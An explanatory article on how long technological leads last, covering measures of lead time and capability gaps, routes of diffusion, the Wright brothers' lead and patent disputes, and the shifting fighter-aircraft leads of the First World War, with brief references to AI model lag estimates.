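# Historical analogies for how quickly technological leads open and close

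## What a technological lead is and how its length is measured

A technological lead is the position of a country, company or laboratory that can do something its rivals cannot yet do, or cannot do as well. Historians have studied such leads mostly through military races to build aircraft, radar, atomic bombs and stealth bombers. Economists study them as part of how inventions spread. Since about 2014, writers on artificial intelligence have drawn on the same history to judge how long the developer of the most capable AI system could expect to stay ahead and what it could do in that time.

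Technological leads have varied widely in length. The United States had the atomic bomb four years before the Soviet Union did, while superiority in fighter aircraft changed hands within months between 1915 and 1918. The difference comes partly from the technologies and partly from what people choose to count. A rival may need ten years to match a capability but only two to find a defence against it, and the leader may or may not gain anything lasting in the meantime. Someone who switches between these three things when arguing about leads can reach almost any conclusion.

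### Time and performance

The leader is the side in front, and a follower is a rival trying to match it. Lead time is how long a given follower takes to reach a capability after the leader has reached it. The capability gap is the difference in their performance at one moment. On a graph of performance over time, lead time is the horizontal distance between the two curves and the capability gap is the vertical distance.

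The percentage gap and the time lag can move in opposite directions, as the economist Sicherl showed in *A New Measure of Disparities in Development* (1987) with wages in Finnish manufacturing. In 1976 men earned 37 percent more an hour than women. Women's real pay equalled what men had earned in 1969, so women were about seven years behind. By 1981 the pay gap had narrowed to 31 percent, but the lag had grown to eleven years, because women's real pay had only reached men's 1970 level. Real wages had almost stopped rising. Over those five years women's pay rose only as much as men's had earlier risen in about eight months, and the percentage gap shrank because men's pay hardly changed.

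The same can happen with machines. When the leader's progress slows, a follower may come close to its performance and still be matching something the leader built long ago. A follower may also halve its lag in time but fall further behind in performance if the leader's progress speeds up.

Sicherl (2011), in *New Understanding and Insights from Time-Series Data Based on Two Generic Measures*, recommended distance in time as a complement to comparisons of level, partly because everyone understands a number of years. Years also allow comparisons between technologies that have no common unit of performance. For example, a three-year lead in radar range is longer than a one-year lead in fighter speed, even though range and speed can't be compared directly.

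### Leads under steady doubling

When a capability grows at a constant rate, a simple formula connects the two measures. Suppose that a number describes the capability and that this number doubles every d months. After T months the leader stands at

L(T) = L(0) × 2^(T/d).

The follower travels the same path t months later, so its level is the one the leader had t months earlier:

F(T) = L(T − t) = L(0) × 2^((T − t)/d).

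Dividing the first by the second gives

L(T) / F(T) = 2^(t/d).

The ratio does not depend on T, so it stays constant as long as both sides keep doubling at the same pace, but the absolute difference between them grows with every doubling.

The same lag in time can mean different gaps in capability, depending on how fast the capability grows. A six-month lag is realistic for AI. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the field, estimates that Chinese models have lagged American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. If the capability doubles every 24 months, a follower six months behind trails by a factor of 2^(6/24), or about 1.2. If it doubles every 4 months, the factor is 2^(6/4), or about 2.8. If the follower cut its lag from six months to three while the doubling time fell from 24 months to 4, the factor would still rise from about 1.2 to about 1.7.

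The formula can also be solved for time, so a follower behind by a factor of R is t = d × log₂(R) months behind. Sicherl wrote the same relation as the natural logarithm of the ratio divided by the growth rate.

This holds only if growth is steady and exponential and the follower repeats the leader's path exactly. Real followers often move faster than the leader did because they know where they are going, and then the same gap corresponds to several different times. Suppose the leader is ahead by a factor of two and doubles every 12 months, while the follower doubles every 8. The leader was at the follower's present level 12 months ago, and the follower will reach the leader's present level in 8 months. But because the leader keeps moving, the follower will catch up only after 24 months. Sicherl distinguished these times and pointed out that the backward-looking lag is a matter of record,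 while the forward-looking one depends on what both sides do next. Historians can observe both, but anyone estimating a lead in progress has to guess the forward-looking lag.

The factor also measures only performance. How much advantage a given ratio confers depends on the contest, which the formula does not take into account. An aircraft 1.2 times as fast as its pursuers can outrun them, but an army with 2.8 times as many trucks as its enemy may still lose.

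### When the clock starts and stops

The measured length of a lead depends on which events mark its start and end, and writers choose different ones, such as a demonstration, fielding or a countermeasure. A demonstration is the first time someone shows that a capability works, whether or not it is in use. Fielding means putting a capability into service in numbers large enough to matter. A countermeasure is a device or tactic that reduces the value of a rival's capability without matching it, as when a defender learns to jam a radar that it could not build.

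| Event | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Year 0 | Year 3 |
| Fielding | Year 4 | Year 9 |
| Countermeasure to the leader's weapon | – | Year 6 |

The two demonstrations are three years apart, and the two dates of fielding are five years apart. The leader has the weapon in service for only two years before it can be countered. The follower fields its weapon nine years after the leader's demonstration, but demonstrates it a year before the leader has fielded anything. Each of these figures is correct, and a book could give any of them as the length of the lead.

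The step from demonstration to fielding can be the hardest part of catching up. The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) gives the example of jet engines. In a single-engine fighter, such as the American F-35, even a 0.1 percent probability of engine failure is unacceptable. China at that time lagged in engines and aerospace software, and such problems had troubled even the J-15, an older design that it could already build and fly.

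Economists meet the same difficulty with civilian technology. In *World Technology Usage Lags*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito (2006) argued that how far a country is behind depends on how much it uses a technology, as well as on whether it uses it at all. They were disputing the view that poor countries cannot be very far behind, since producers in India, for instance, use computers and mobile phones. They measured a country's lag as the number of years since the United States last used a technology as intensively, per head, as that country does now. This measure shows lags even for countries that have the technology. Uruguay in 1990 produced as much electricity per head as the United States had in 1949, a lag of 41 years. Spain in 2002 had about as many personal computers per head as the United States had in 1989, a lag of 13 years.

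A lag of this sort combines late arrival of a technology with low use of it. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) separates the two by fitting a common curve to data on 25 major technologies in 139 countries. The curve shifts sideways when a technology reaches a country late and downwards when the country uses it less. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, make a similar distinction in their model of two economies competing over artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the breadth of human ability). In that model, the follower can trail in the quality of its technology, in how intensively it deploys the technology and in its hardware. These gaps affect one another, because better technology makes wider deployment easier and deployment brings experience that improves the technology.

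Countermeasures are harder to date, because armies improvise many of them. An unsigned essay on the military-history site Weapons and Warfare claims that a countermeasure often appears almost as soon as anyone notices the breakthrough. This generalisation is weak evidence about timing, but the reasoning behind it is sound enough. A defender only has to counteract a weapon's effect, and can sometimes do so with equipment it already owns.

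When a lead ends also depends on how strictly one defines "same". Epoch AI compared open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, with the best closed ones between January and late May 2026. On an index that combines scores from many tests, it found an average lag of four months and an average gap of eight points. It counted an open model as having caught up once its score was not lower than the closed model's by a statistically significant margin. A stricter rule, which is also reasonable, requires the open model's estimated score to be higher, and this lengthens the lag to six months. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, from October 2025, counted the Chinese model DeepSeek-V2 as having caught up with OpenAI's GPT-4 after about 14 months, although it scored 125 to GPT-4's 126.

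Secrecy is another source of error. Epoch AI warns that leading companies do not always release their most capable models, so a lag calculated from published models may understate the true one. The problem is worse for military programmes, since a weapon may work for years before outsiders learn of it. Followers may also hide their progress, in which case the leader may think it is ahead after a follower has caught up.

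### How followers catch up

Diffusion is the spread of a technology by copying, trade, espionage, movement of people or independent discovery. The most direct route is to copy a captured or purchased example. Engineers take the machine apart, measure it and try to reproduce it. They learn the design this way but not every step of manufacture, so they may have to work out the alloys, tolerances and test procedures themselves.

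Espionage can supply some of what a rival can't learn by examining the product itself, including drawings, test results and the approaches that the leader tried and abandoned. Hired experts who have built the technology know which steps go wrong and how to fix them, and much of this is never written down. Rivals can also make the discovery independently. If the underlying science is public and several groups are working on the same problem, the second may succeed shortly after the first without having learned anything from it. Leaders also publish their work. Lawfare cites the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, which Google described openly in 2017 and which OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used to overtake Google.

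The last route is the knowledge that the technology is possible. Before a demonstration, a government deciding whether to pay for an expensive project must allow for the chance that it will never work. Afterwards that doubt is gone, and the government can spend with more confidence and drop other lines of research. *How to Become a First Mover*, a study of military drones, draws a related distinction between the states that first developed drones and the second movers that adopted them after others had shown their effectiveness. A leader that uses a weapon openly reveals that such a weapon is possible, even if it guards its drawings and its engineers.

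Researchers disagree about how much time these routes save. Scholars of international relations have generally held that followers have an "advantage of backwardness", because they can use research that the leader paid for. Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that this advantage has largely disappeared for modern weapons. Imperial Germany could build a battleship comparable to the *Dreadnought*, the British ship that made earlier battleships obsolete, but China was still struggling to build jet fighters that matched American ones. They attribute the change to an enormous increase in complexity, which leaves an imitator with so much to master that imitation no longer saves time or money.

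*From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019), a reply in The Diplomat, objects that Gilli and Gilli say little about the arms trade. States sell weapons and sometimes the technology for making them, and a buyer may learn more by producing weapons with the seller than by spying. Testimony in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology* supports part of each position. The witness attributed the improvement in Chinese weapons mainly to better manufacturing together with foreign components and technology, which China obtained through both commerce and espionage. On this account, access to foreign technology helped China a great deal, but China had already learned to manufacture. The same technology would be much less useful to a state without the factories.

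### Where the familiar cases come from

Writers who argue from this history choose their own examples rather than sampling cases at random. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, the AI forecaster Kokotajlo (2019) asked whether one AI project could gain an overwhelming advantage over the rest of the world even if AI improved gradually, and he labelled his essay an "argument by analogy to historical cases". The usual cases are few and range from the Wright brothers through the two world wars to the atomic bomb and stealth aircraft. They are famous races, mostly between near equals who badly wanted the same thing and had the resources to pursue it.

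Historical analogies for technological leads rarely include inventions that no rival tried to match, or followers too poor to compete. This selection probably makes leads between unequal parties look shorter than they are. Uruguay, for example, trailed the United States by 41 years in electricity production, but the two countries were not racing.

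## Early aviation, 1903 to 1914

At the end of 1905, Wilbur and Orville Wright had the only working aeroplane in the world, and only they could fly it. Less than four years later, rivals in France and the United States were flying faster and for longer, and by 1914 the United States had fallen far behind Europe. The Wrights' lead over the Europeans lasted about three years by the most natural count, though other counts range from under eight months to almost four years.

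### What the Wrights had that others lacked

Many early experimenters wanted an aeroplane that would keep itself level while the pilot steered it like a boat. The Wrights expected the pilot to balance the machine constantly, as a cyclist does. The pilot therefore had to control it about three axes: pitch (nose up or down), roll (wings tilting to either side) and yaw (nose left or right). A movable surface in front of the wings controlled pitch, and a rudder behind them controlled yaw. The pilot controlled roll by pulling wires that twisted the wings, so that one side met the air at a steeper angle and rose.

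When the Wright brothers twisted the wings, the rising wing met more air resistance, which dragged the nose the wrong way. Wright (1903), in *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, explained the remedy to Chanute, a Chicago engineer who had long corresponded with the brothers. The wires that twisted the wings also moved the rudder, which corrected the swing. Wright told Chanute not to publish this, because France and Germany would not uphold a patent on anything already in print. In 1905 the brothers gave the rudder its own control, and their turns became more reliable.

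They also had better data on wings. Engineers of the time calculated lift as

L = k × S × V² × C,

where S is the area of the wing, V its speed through the air, C a number that depends on its shape and angle, and k a constant. The usual value of k, in pounds, feet and miles per hour, was 0.005. The Wrights' early gliders lifted much less than this predicted, and the brothers concluded that k was about 0.0033, so the standard calculation overstated lift by half. To find C they built a wind tunnel in the autumn of 1901 and measured small model wings in it. According to the timeline in *The Wilbur and Orville Wright Papers*, they made between 700 and 1,000 glides the next autumn, the longest of them 622½ feet.

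In December 1902 the Wright brothers began work on propellers. They treated a propeller as a wing travelling in a circle, so they could design it with their wing data. Their propellers converted about three-quarters of the engine's power into useful work, and an engine of about 12 horsepower was therefore enough to fly. In 1906 the Brazilian Alberto Santos-Dumont used 50 horsepower to fly 220 metres in France.

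### Twenty-two months of progress and a halt

On 17 December 1903, near Kitty Hawk in North Carolina, the Wright brothers made four powered flights, the longest covering 852 feet in 59 seconds. The flights were only a demonstration, as the machine flew more or less straight into a strong wind, and a gust wrecked it later that day.

Invention & Technology's *How The Airplane Learned To Fly* recounts that Wilbur later wrote that he and Orville had stood at "a fork in the road". They could keep flight as a hobby or stake all their time and money on it, and they chose the latter. They moved to Huffman Prairie, a pasture near Dayton, and made 105 flights there in 1904, the best lasting just over five minutes. In a letter to their congressman, Wright and Wright (1905) described the resulting machine as "fitted for practical use", though they admitted they had not had time to become very skilled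 at handling it. On 5 October 1905 Wilbur circled the field for 24⅕ miles in 39 minutes and 23⅘ seconds, until he ran short of fuel.

Wright told Chanute that month that the brothers had never intended to show the machine before agreeing on a sale. Chanute (1905), in *Octave Chanute to Wilbur Wright*, called it "a perfect marvel" that they had kept their flights out of the newspapers for so long. They took the machine apart in November, and neither flew again until May 1908.

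The Wrights spent most of the interval looking for a government that would buy their aeroplane. According to the National Park Service's *What Dreams We Have*, they wanted $200,000 and would not fly for a buyer until they had a signed contract, although the buyer would owe nothing if the machine failed. A French syndicate signed in December 1905 and put down $5,000. In March 1906 a French commission visited Dayton, looked at photographs, talked to witnesses and recommended the purchase. But the crisis over Morocco that had made France want an aeroplane had passed. The French government asked for another year of exclusive rights and a guaranteed altitude of 600 feet, and the talks collapsed. A British officer who came in August thought the price was exorbitant, and Britain spent the money on its own research. The American government answered the brothers' proposals as if they were requests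 for research funds.

For more than two years nobody else in the world could fly as the Wrights could, but they did not sell a single aeroplane. Wilbur later denied that secrecy or price had hurt them. In January 1908 he wrote that asking half as much, or even a quarter, would probably have produced the same result, a claim that fits the French negotiations better than the British ones. He also thought that his rivals' failures had hurt him more than their successes. He told Chanute later that month that every French accident made army officers doubt that any aeroplane could be practical. As early as November 1905, he had welcomed a French success because it would force other European governments to come to Dayton.

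### Wilbur Wright's forecast

In October 1906 Chanute warned the Wright brothers that the Europeans were gaining on them. Wilbur replied in a letter, quoted in Invention & Technology's *The Wright Brothers How They Failed*, that "no one will be able to develop a practical flyer within five years". When Santos-Dumont flew about 200 feet later that month, Wilbur said that he had only jumped. Wilbur thought it would be time to act when someone flew more than 300 feet and landed safely in a moderate wind, which he did not expect for several years. On 12 November Santos-Dumont flew 722 feet.

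Wilbur Wright was right that Santos-Dumont's flying fell far short of what the Wrights had achieved in 1905. *Navigating the Air*, an essay of the time, judged that Santos-Dumont had barely got as far as the Wrights had by the end of 1903, which put him almost three years behind.

On 1 January 1908 Wilbur Wright still held, in a letter to Chanute, that "an independent solution of the flying problem would require at least five years". His evidence was that the French machines of 1907 had improved little on the one Santos-Dumont flew in 1906. He also recalled that three French enthusiasts had promised to surpass the Wrights within three months, and that two years had passed since. Chanute answered that he had feared the competition more than Wilbur did. On 13 January Henri Farman, flying a machine built by the Voisin brothers, won a prize of 50,000 francs for a closed circuit of one kilometre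 near Paris. On 16 January Wilbur still remarked that others had progressed much more slowly than people had expected.

Farman flew further and longer than the Wrights' best of 1905 in October 1908, two years after Wilbur had allowed at least five. The French enthusiasts did worse, since they had allowed three months for something that took more than two and a half years. Wilbur overestimated the time by a factor of about 2.5 and they underestimated it by a factor of about eleven. (American officials would also overestimate how long their lead in atomic bombs would last.)

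In his 1906 letter, Wilbur wrote about anyone building a practical aeroplane, but in his 1908 letter he wrote about an *independent* solution. Hardly any French flight could refute the later claim, because the French had been reading about the Wrights since 1903. He also wrongly assumed that rivals would have to solve the problems he had solved, in much the same way. Farman's aircraft of January 1908 had no means of controlling roll and went round its circuit in a flat, skidding turn, but its powerful engine was enough to win the prize.

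### Reading the lead off the records

The table gives the longest flights of the Wrights and of pilots in European machines at various dates. Each speed is the flight's distance divided by its time, and the first is low because the Wrights were flying into a strong wind.

| Date | Pilot | Duration | Distance | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 December 1903 | Wilbur Wright | 59 s | 0.16 miles | 10 mph |
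| 9 November 1904 | Wilbur Wright | 5 min 4 s | nearly 3 miles | about 35 mph |
| 5 October 1905 | Wilbur Wright | 39 min 24 s | 24.2 miles | 37 mph |
| 12 November 1906 | Santos-Dumont | 21 s | 0.14 miles | 23 mph |
| 9 November 1907 | Farman | 1 min 14 s | 0.64 miles | 31 mph |
| 13 January 1908 | Farman | 1 min 28 s | at least 0.62 miles | at least 25 mph |
| 2 October 1908 | Farman | about 44 min | about 25 miles | about 34 mph |
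| 31 December 1908 | Wilbur Wright | 2 h 20 min | about 77 miles | 33 mph |
| 25 July 1909 | Blériot (English Channel) | about 37 min | about 23 miles | about 37 mph |
| 27 August 1909 | Farman (Reims) | 3 h 5 min | 112 miles | 36 mph |

Europeans took almost four years to beat the Wright brothers' 59-second flight of December 1903. They took a little over three years to match the closed circle that Wilbur Wright first flew in September 1904, and almost exactly three years to beat the brothers' flight of October 1905. The record Wilbur set on the last day of 1908 lasted less than eight months.

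Three years is the best single estimate of the Wrights' lead, because their 1905 machine was the first that could turn, climb and stay up until its fuel ran low. This estimate probably understates what they could have achieved. They set no new records from October 1905 to May 1908, so the Europeans had only to catch up with their 1905 performance. Wilbur quickly pulled ahead once he began flying in earnest again, and his best flight of 1908 was more than three times as long as any European's. The gap in capability was then very large, but the lead in time was short, because the French now had dozens of people working on the problem and had seen how he did it.

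The official international list of records gives a different history. It begins with Santos-Dumont in November 1906, because no official observers had watched the Wrights' earlier flights, and it shows the Americans overtaking the French in September 1908.

### How France overtook the United States

Wilbur Wright first flew in public on 8 August 1908, at a racecourse near Le Mans. The flight lasted less than two minutes, but he banked and turned with a precision no European could match, and French critics who had called the brothers frauds apologised in print. That autumn Henri Farman fitted his aircraft with ailerons, hinged surfaces on the wings that control roll. Louis Blériot controlled roll by twisting the wings of the monoplane in which he crossed the Channel in July 1909.

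The French could have learned the Wrights' method of controlling roll years before the 1908 flights at Le Mans. Chanute described it in a lecture in Paris in 1903, which the magazine *L'Aérophile* reported, and the same magazine published the details of the Wrights' French patent in January 1906. Robert Esnault-Pelterie built a copy of their 1902 glider in 1904 and said that it performed as well as the original, according to Dayton History Books. Most of his colleagues ignored the information or did not see why it mattered until a few minutes of flying at Le Mans persuaded them. Those flights don't explain all of France's progress, however, because French flights had already lengthened from under two minutes in January 1908 to about twenty in July.

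France also had far more people trying to build aeroplanes. *Navigating the Air* listed about a dozen French builders and groups who had tested full-sized machines or begun work on them by the end of 1906. Wealthy enthusiasts offered prizes for flights of 25 metres, then 100 metres, then a one-kilometre circuit, so a builder could win money and attention with a machine that was still quite bad. The Wrights didn't need these intermediate goals and refused to enter, partly because spectators might have copied their machine. French builders could also buy good engines. Léon Levavasseur's Antoinette motors, of 25 and 50 horsepower, were light enough to lift a badly shaped aeroplane with an inefficient propeller, so French builders could fly without much of what the Wrights had learned in their wind tunnel.

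By August 1909, when the first great flying meeting opened at Reims, the Wrights had lost their lead in performance. *Invention & Technology* counts 23 different aeroplanes in the air there and says they broke all of the Wrights' speed and altitude records. The brothers did not attend. Their American rival Glenn Curtiss, a motorcycle builder from New York State, won the main speed race, the Gordon Bennett Trophy. He also sold aeroplanes for $5,000 when the Wrights charged $25,000.

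No American aircraft won the race again before the war, although an American pilot won in 1911 in a French machine.

| Year | Place | Winning aircraft | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1909 | Reims | Curtiss (American) | 47 mph |
| 1910 | New York | Blériot (French) | 61 mph |
| 1911 | Eastchurch, England | Nieuport (French) | 78 mph |
| 1912 | Chicago | Deperdussin (French) | 105 mph |
| 1913 | Reims | Deperdussin (French) | 125 mph |

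The winning speed rose by a factor of about 2.7 in four years, doubling roughly every 35 months. At that rate, a builder who made no progress for three years would find rivals flying twice as fast. The Wrights had made no progress for almost that long between 1905 and 1908, but they lost much less of their lead because nobody else was yet improving at that pace.

Military spending then widened the gap. The French army began buying aeroplanes after Reims and soon became the industry's main customer. Congress first voted money specifically for army aviation in 1911, when it provided $125,000. When war broke out in August 1914, Germany had roughly 230 aircraft ready for the front and France roughly 140, and Britain sent about 60 across the Channel. Historians' totals vary with what they count as ready. When the United States joined the war in April 1917, its army had about 55 training aeroplanes,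 nearly all obsolete, by General Pershing's later account.

*After the Wright Brothers Why Did US Mostly Lose the Airplane Market* (Conversable Economist, 2015) quotes the historian Tom Crouch, who writes that every American who flew into combat in the First World War did so in an aeroplane designed entirely and built almost entirely in Europe, except the naval pilots who hunted submarines in Curtiss flying boats. By 1917 Europe had been fighting for almost three years, so this dependence reflects wartime development as well as the earlier lag. The race results show that the lag existed before the war.

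### Did the Wright patents hold America back?

One popular explanation for the American decline is the Wrights' patent lawsuits. Their American patent, granted in May 1906, covered their control system. Curtiss used ailerons instead of twisting the wings, but the brothers argued that the patent covered any such method, and they sued him in August 1909. They won in 1913 and again on appeal in January 1914. Orville then demanded 20 percent of the receipts of any company that built and sold aeroplanes.

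The patent suits damaged the Wrights' own company. Wilbur, its best engineer and best witness, spent much of his last years in court. He wrote that it made the brothers very sad to think what they might have accomplished with the time. After Wilbur died in 1912, Orville was reluctant to adopt improvements from men he had accused of stealing. *Invention & Technology* calls the company's Model C obsolete by 1913, and nine people died in crashes of Wright Models B and C in a single year.

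Katznelson and Howells (2015), in *The myth of the early aviation patent hold-up*, reject the broader claim that fear of the Wrights' patent kept other Americans from building aeroplanes until the government stepped in. They argue that manufacturers faced no patent barrier in a market where the government was the dominant buyer, and that officials created the story of a hold-up. According to the summary of their findings in *Patent Wars Sidebar*, production, patenting and investment were all rising in the years before 1917, and the 1913 ruling did not reverse this. Their 2014 article for Oxford University Press adds that the Wrights, after winning, never got an injunction to stop Curtiss from manufacturing. (A court had issued a temporary one in 1910, but Curtiss posted a bond and carried on until a higher court lifted it.) Barnett (2016), in *The Anti-Commons Revisited*, also attributes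 the industry's slow start to causes outside the law, and Crouch finds little solid evidence that the suits did serious harm.

Patent Progress' *Yes, The Aviation Industry Was Nearly Derailed by the Wright Brothers’ Patent* (2015) disputes this and says that one of Katznelson and Howells's main contentions is inaccurate. Its author expected Katznelson and Howells's article to be used against patent reform, so both sides were arguing about patent policy as well as aeroplanes.

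The dates favour Katznelson and Howells. French builders passed the Wrights at Reims in the same month that the brothers sued Curtiss, so the suit can't have caused the original loss of the lead. Curtiss, the main defendant, had the largest aircraft company in the United States by the spring of 1914. Small government orders more simply explain the industry's small size. But rising production before 1917 doesn't prove that the patents did no harm, since output might have risen faster without them, and European war orders would have raised it anyway. The evidence rules out a blockade, but the patents may still have taken up a modest amount of money and engineers' time.

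In 1917 the government pressed the manufacturers to form a patent pool, whose members could use each other's patents for a fee. *Invention & Technology* reports that Curtiss and the Wright company's successor, Wright-Martin, received $2 million each. Katznelson and Howells stress that the royalty to the holder of the Wright patent was only 1 percent, at a time when Congress thought 5 percent fair for a patent owned by an enemy national. They think the government used its power as the dominant buyer to get the invention cheaply. The $2 million payments are compatible with the low royalty because members paid through a small charge on each aeroplane until the payments reached the agreed total. The pool lasted until 1975.

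## Fighter aircraft in the First World War

During the First World War, leads in fighter aircraft lasted between six and ten months, compared with about three years for the Wright brothers' lead over their European rivals. Germany took the lead three times and the Allies, chiefly France and Britain, took it twice, but none of these leads decided the war. The side in the lead could photograph enemy trenches and direct its artillery with less interference, and it usually lost fewer airmen.

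### Firing through the propeller

Armies went to war in 1914 with aircraft for reconnaissance and soon wanted to shoot down the enemy's. The best weapon was a machine gun fixed straight ahead, because the pilot could aim it by aiming the whole aircraft. But most aircraft had the propeller at the front, in the line of fire. A synchronising gear made the gun fire only when no blade was in the way.

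Engineers kept bullets from hitting the propeller by having the engine trigger each shot. A cam, which is a wheel with a bump on its rim, turned at the same speed as the propeller. Once per turn, when the blades were clear of the gun, the bump pushed a rod that tripped the trigger. If a round was ready, the gun fired a single shot. If the gun was still reloading, it fired on a later turn. A propeller of the time turned about 20 times a second, so the gun had about 20 chances to fire every second and used about seven of them. Blocking the gun whenever a blade passed would not have worked, because the propeller's two blades crossed in front of it about 40 times a second and the gaps between them were too short for the gun to complete its cycle.

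A slight delay in firing could wreck the propeller. A propeller turning 20 times a second moves about 72 degrees in the time it takes a cartridge to fire a hundredth of a second late. The gun also had to fire the instant the trigger moved. The Lewis gun, the standard British aircraft weapon, fired after an unpredictable interval and was useless for shooting through the propeller. Guns based on the older Maxim design, including the German guns and the British Vickers, kept a round ready in a closed breech and worked well.

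The idea of synchronising a machine gun with the propeller was public before the war. Franz Schneider, a Swiss engineer working in Germany, patented a synchronising gear in July 1913, and a German aviation magazine published it the next year. In France, Raymond Saulnier built and tested a gear, but gave up on it because the gun he had borrowed from the army was unsuitable. He instead used steel wedges on the propeller blades to deflect the bullets that hit them. The French pilot Roland Garros used these wedges to shoot down three German aircraft in April 1915. On 18 April ground fire forced him down behind German lines. He burned his aircraft, but enough of the propeller survived for the Germans to study.

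The German army asked several manufacturers to copy the wedges, but the wedges were too weak for steel-jacketed German bullets. The company of Anthony Fokker, a Dutch aircraft builder working in Germany, produced a true synchronising gear instead, and Fokker demonstrated it near Berlin on 19 and 20 May, a month after Garros's capture. He later claimed to have invented it in 48 hours, but historians now think his engineers had started before the capture. Their gear closely followed Saulnier's patent. The capture of Garros's propeller probably did more to convince the German army that it needed such a weapon than to show Fokker how to make one.

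### Five leads in three and a half years

On 1 July 1915 a German pilot, Kurt Wintgens, forced down a French aircraft with a synchronised gun. He was flying an early Fokker Eindecker, a monoplane that was difficult to fly and unremarkable apart from its gun. Germany had only about 15 Eindeckers in service at the end of July and 40 by December. Their pilots learned to dive out of the sun, fire a long burst and keep diving until they were out of range. British journalists later called the period the "Fokker Scourge".

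British losses were smaller than that name suggests. The Royal Flying Corps (RFC), the British army's air service, lost 120 aircraft in the eight months from June 1915 to January 1916. Its monthly losses rose only from 15 in July to 17 in December, even though it had nearly doubled its aircraft at the front between March and September. Losses then reached 30 in January. Fokker pilots officially claimed only 28 victories in the second half of 1915, many of them over French aircraft.

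The Eindecker did more damage to reconnaissance. From 14 January 1916 every British reconnaissance aircraft had to fly with three escorts and turn back if it lost them, so the same number of aircraft could carry out far fewer missions. In February the RFC assigned twelve escorts to one reconnaissance aircraft, but bad weather prevented the flight.

The Allies countered the Eindecker before they had a synchronising gear in service. The French Nieuport 11 carried its gun above the upper wing and fired over the propeller. The British DH.2 had its engine and propeller behind the pilot, so nothing blocked the gun. Both reached the front in the first two months of 1916, six to seven months after Wintgens's first combat, and could outmanoeuvre the Eindecker. The French also grouped their Nieuports into fighter squadrons, which outnumbered the Fokkers that still flew alone or in pairs.

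To keep the gear secret, Germany had forbidden its Fokker pilots to cross the lines. This gained little, because the British firm Vickers started producing its own gear, which also drew on Saulnier's patent, in December 1915, four months before the British captured a Fokker they could examine. The first British aircraft with a synchronised gun arrived in France on 25 March 1916, nearly nine months after Wintgens's combat. Britain did not equip all its fighters with a thoroughly reliable gear until November 1917. It therefore took Britain nine months to match Germany if one counts a first example, or 28 months if one counts a dependable weapon in general use.

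By the summer of 1916 the German air service was ordering copies of the Nieuport, though manufacturers built only a few. The Albatros fighters of that autumn were a much better response. They carried two synchronised guns when most Allied fighters had one, and Germany gave them to new specialist squadrons called Jagdstaffeln, or Jastas, led by experienced pilots. A Jasta first flew them in combat on 17 September, and Germany had air superiority by November. An improved model, the Albatros D.III, followed around the turn of the year.

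Britain replied in mid-1917 with the Sopwith Camel (which also had two synchronised guns), the S.E.5a and a better version of the two-seat Bristol Fighter. By July most British squadrons in France had modern aircraft. Germany's last successful fighter, the Fokker D.VII, reached the front in the spring of 1918. It climbed well and remained easy to control at high altitude, and many pilots thought it the best fighter of the war.

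| Leader | Start | End | Length | Technical cause | How the lead ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | July 1915 | February 1916 | about 8 months | Synchronised gun on the Fokker Eindecker | Nieuport 11 and DH.2, with guns clear of the propeller |
| Allies | March 1916 | September 1916 | about 6 months | More manoeuvrable fighters, grouped in squadrons | Albatros fighters with two synchronised guns |
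| Germany | September 1916 | July 1917 | about 10 months | Firepower and performance of the Albatros | Camel, S.E.5a and improved Bristol Fighter |
| Allies | July 1917 | April 1918 | about 10 months | New British types in large numbers | Fokker D.VII |
| Germany | May 1918 | November 1918 | about 6 months | Climb and handling of the D.VII | Armistice |

Each of these dates could shift by a month or two, since new fighters arrived squadron by squadron. The dates also refer to aircraft quality, which is different from control of the air. The historian Richard Hallion holds that Germany could never again seriously contest control of the air after April 1917, although its best fighter arrived a year later.

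The leads were short partly because both sides had good engineers, competent factories and captured examples of each other's aircraft. Heavy losses probably shortened them further, because an air force that had to replace much of its fleet every few months could do so with a new type. Leads in fighters changed hands in much the same way in the Second World War.

Still, a follower could not catch up just by knowing that it was behind. According to Marr's *Haig and Trenchard* (2014), Hugh Trenchard, who commanded the RFC in France, warned the head of the British army in September 1916 about a German aircraft superior to most British ones. In February 1917 he complained officially that he was not getting enough advanced aircraft and predicted heavier casualties. The new fighters did not arrive in quantity until that summer.

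### April 1917

In April 1917 the British army attacked at Arras in northern France. The Royal Flying Corps (RFC) had about 365 serviceable aircraft there, including roughly 120 fighters, and the Germans had about 195, including roughly 100 fighters. Over the month, which the British later named "Bloody April", the RFC lost between 245 and 275 aircraft. Marr gives the higher figure, along with 421 aircrew casualties, including 207 killed in action. The German air service recorded losing 66 aircraft, about one for every four the British lost.

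Each side's records of its own losses are much more reliable than its pilots' claims about enemy losses. On 29 April, British airmen claimed 11 German aircraft destroyed and another 21 falling out of control, but the Germans recorded losing four.

The Albatros D.III was better than most of the aircraft it met, but the British had a few good fighters. On 22 April, two pilots in Sopwith Triplanes fought 14 German aircraft for 45 minutes and drove them off. A new design did not always help, though. On 5 April, five Albatros fighters under Manfred von Richthofen shot down four of the six Bristol Fighters on a patrol. The aircraft was only part of the problem that day. The squadron had never been in combat, and the Bristol later became a successful fighter, after its makers had improved it and its pilots had changed their tactics.

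British pilots were also much less prepared. Some reached the front with as few as 35 hours of flying, while new German pilots usually had 90 to 100. In 1916 the official British minimum had been only 15 hours. Marr credits Trenchard's complaints with raising it to 20, including at least two hours on the type the pilot would fly in combat. Skill also made a great difference among the Germans. Richthofen's squadron, with a nominal strength of 14 aircraft, claimed 89 victories in April, equal to about a third of all British losses. Other German squadrons flying the same Albatros claimed far fewer.

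The Germans made the most of a small force. Observers on the ground tracked British formations and telephoned their positions, so German fighters could attack only when the odds were good. The British often failed to bring their escorts and reconnaissance aircraft together. On 13 April, six new R.E.8 two-seaters from one squadron set out to photograph a German defensive line. Their escort did not arrive in time, and Richthofen's fighters shot down all six. Two days earlier, three R.E.8s from the same squadron had photographed part of the line with hardly any opposition.

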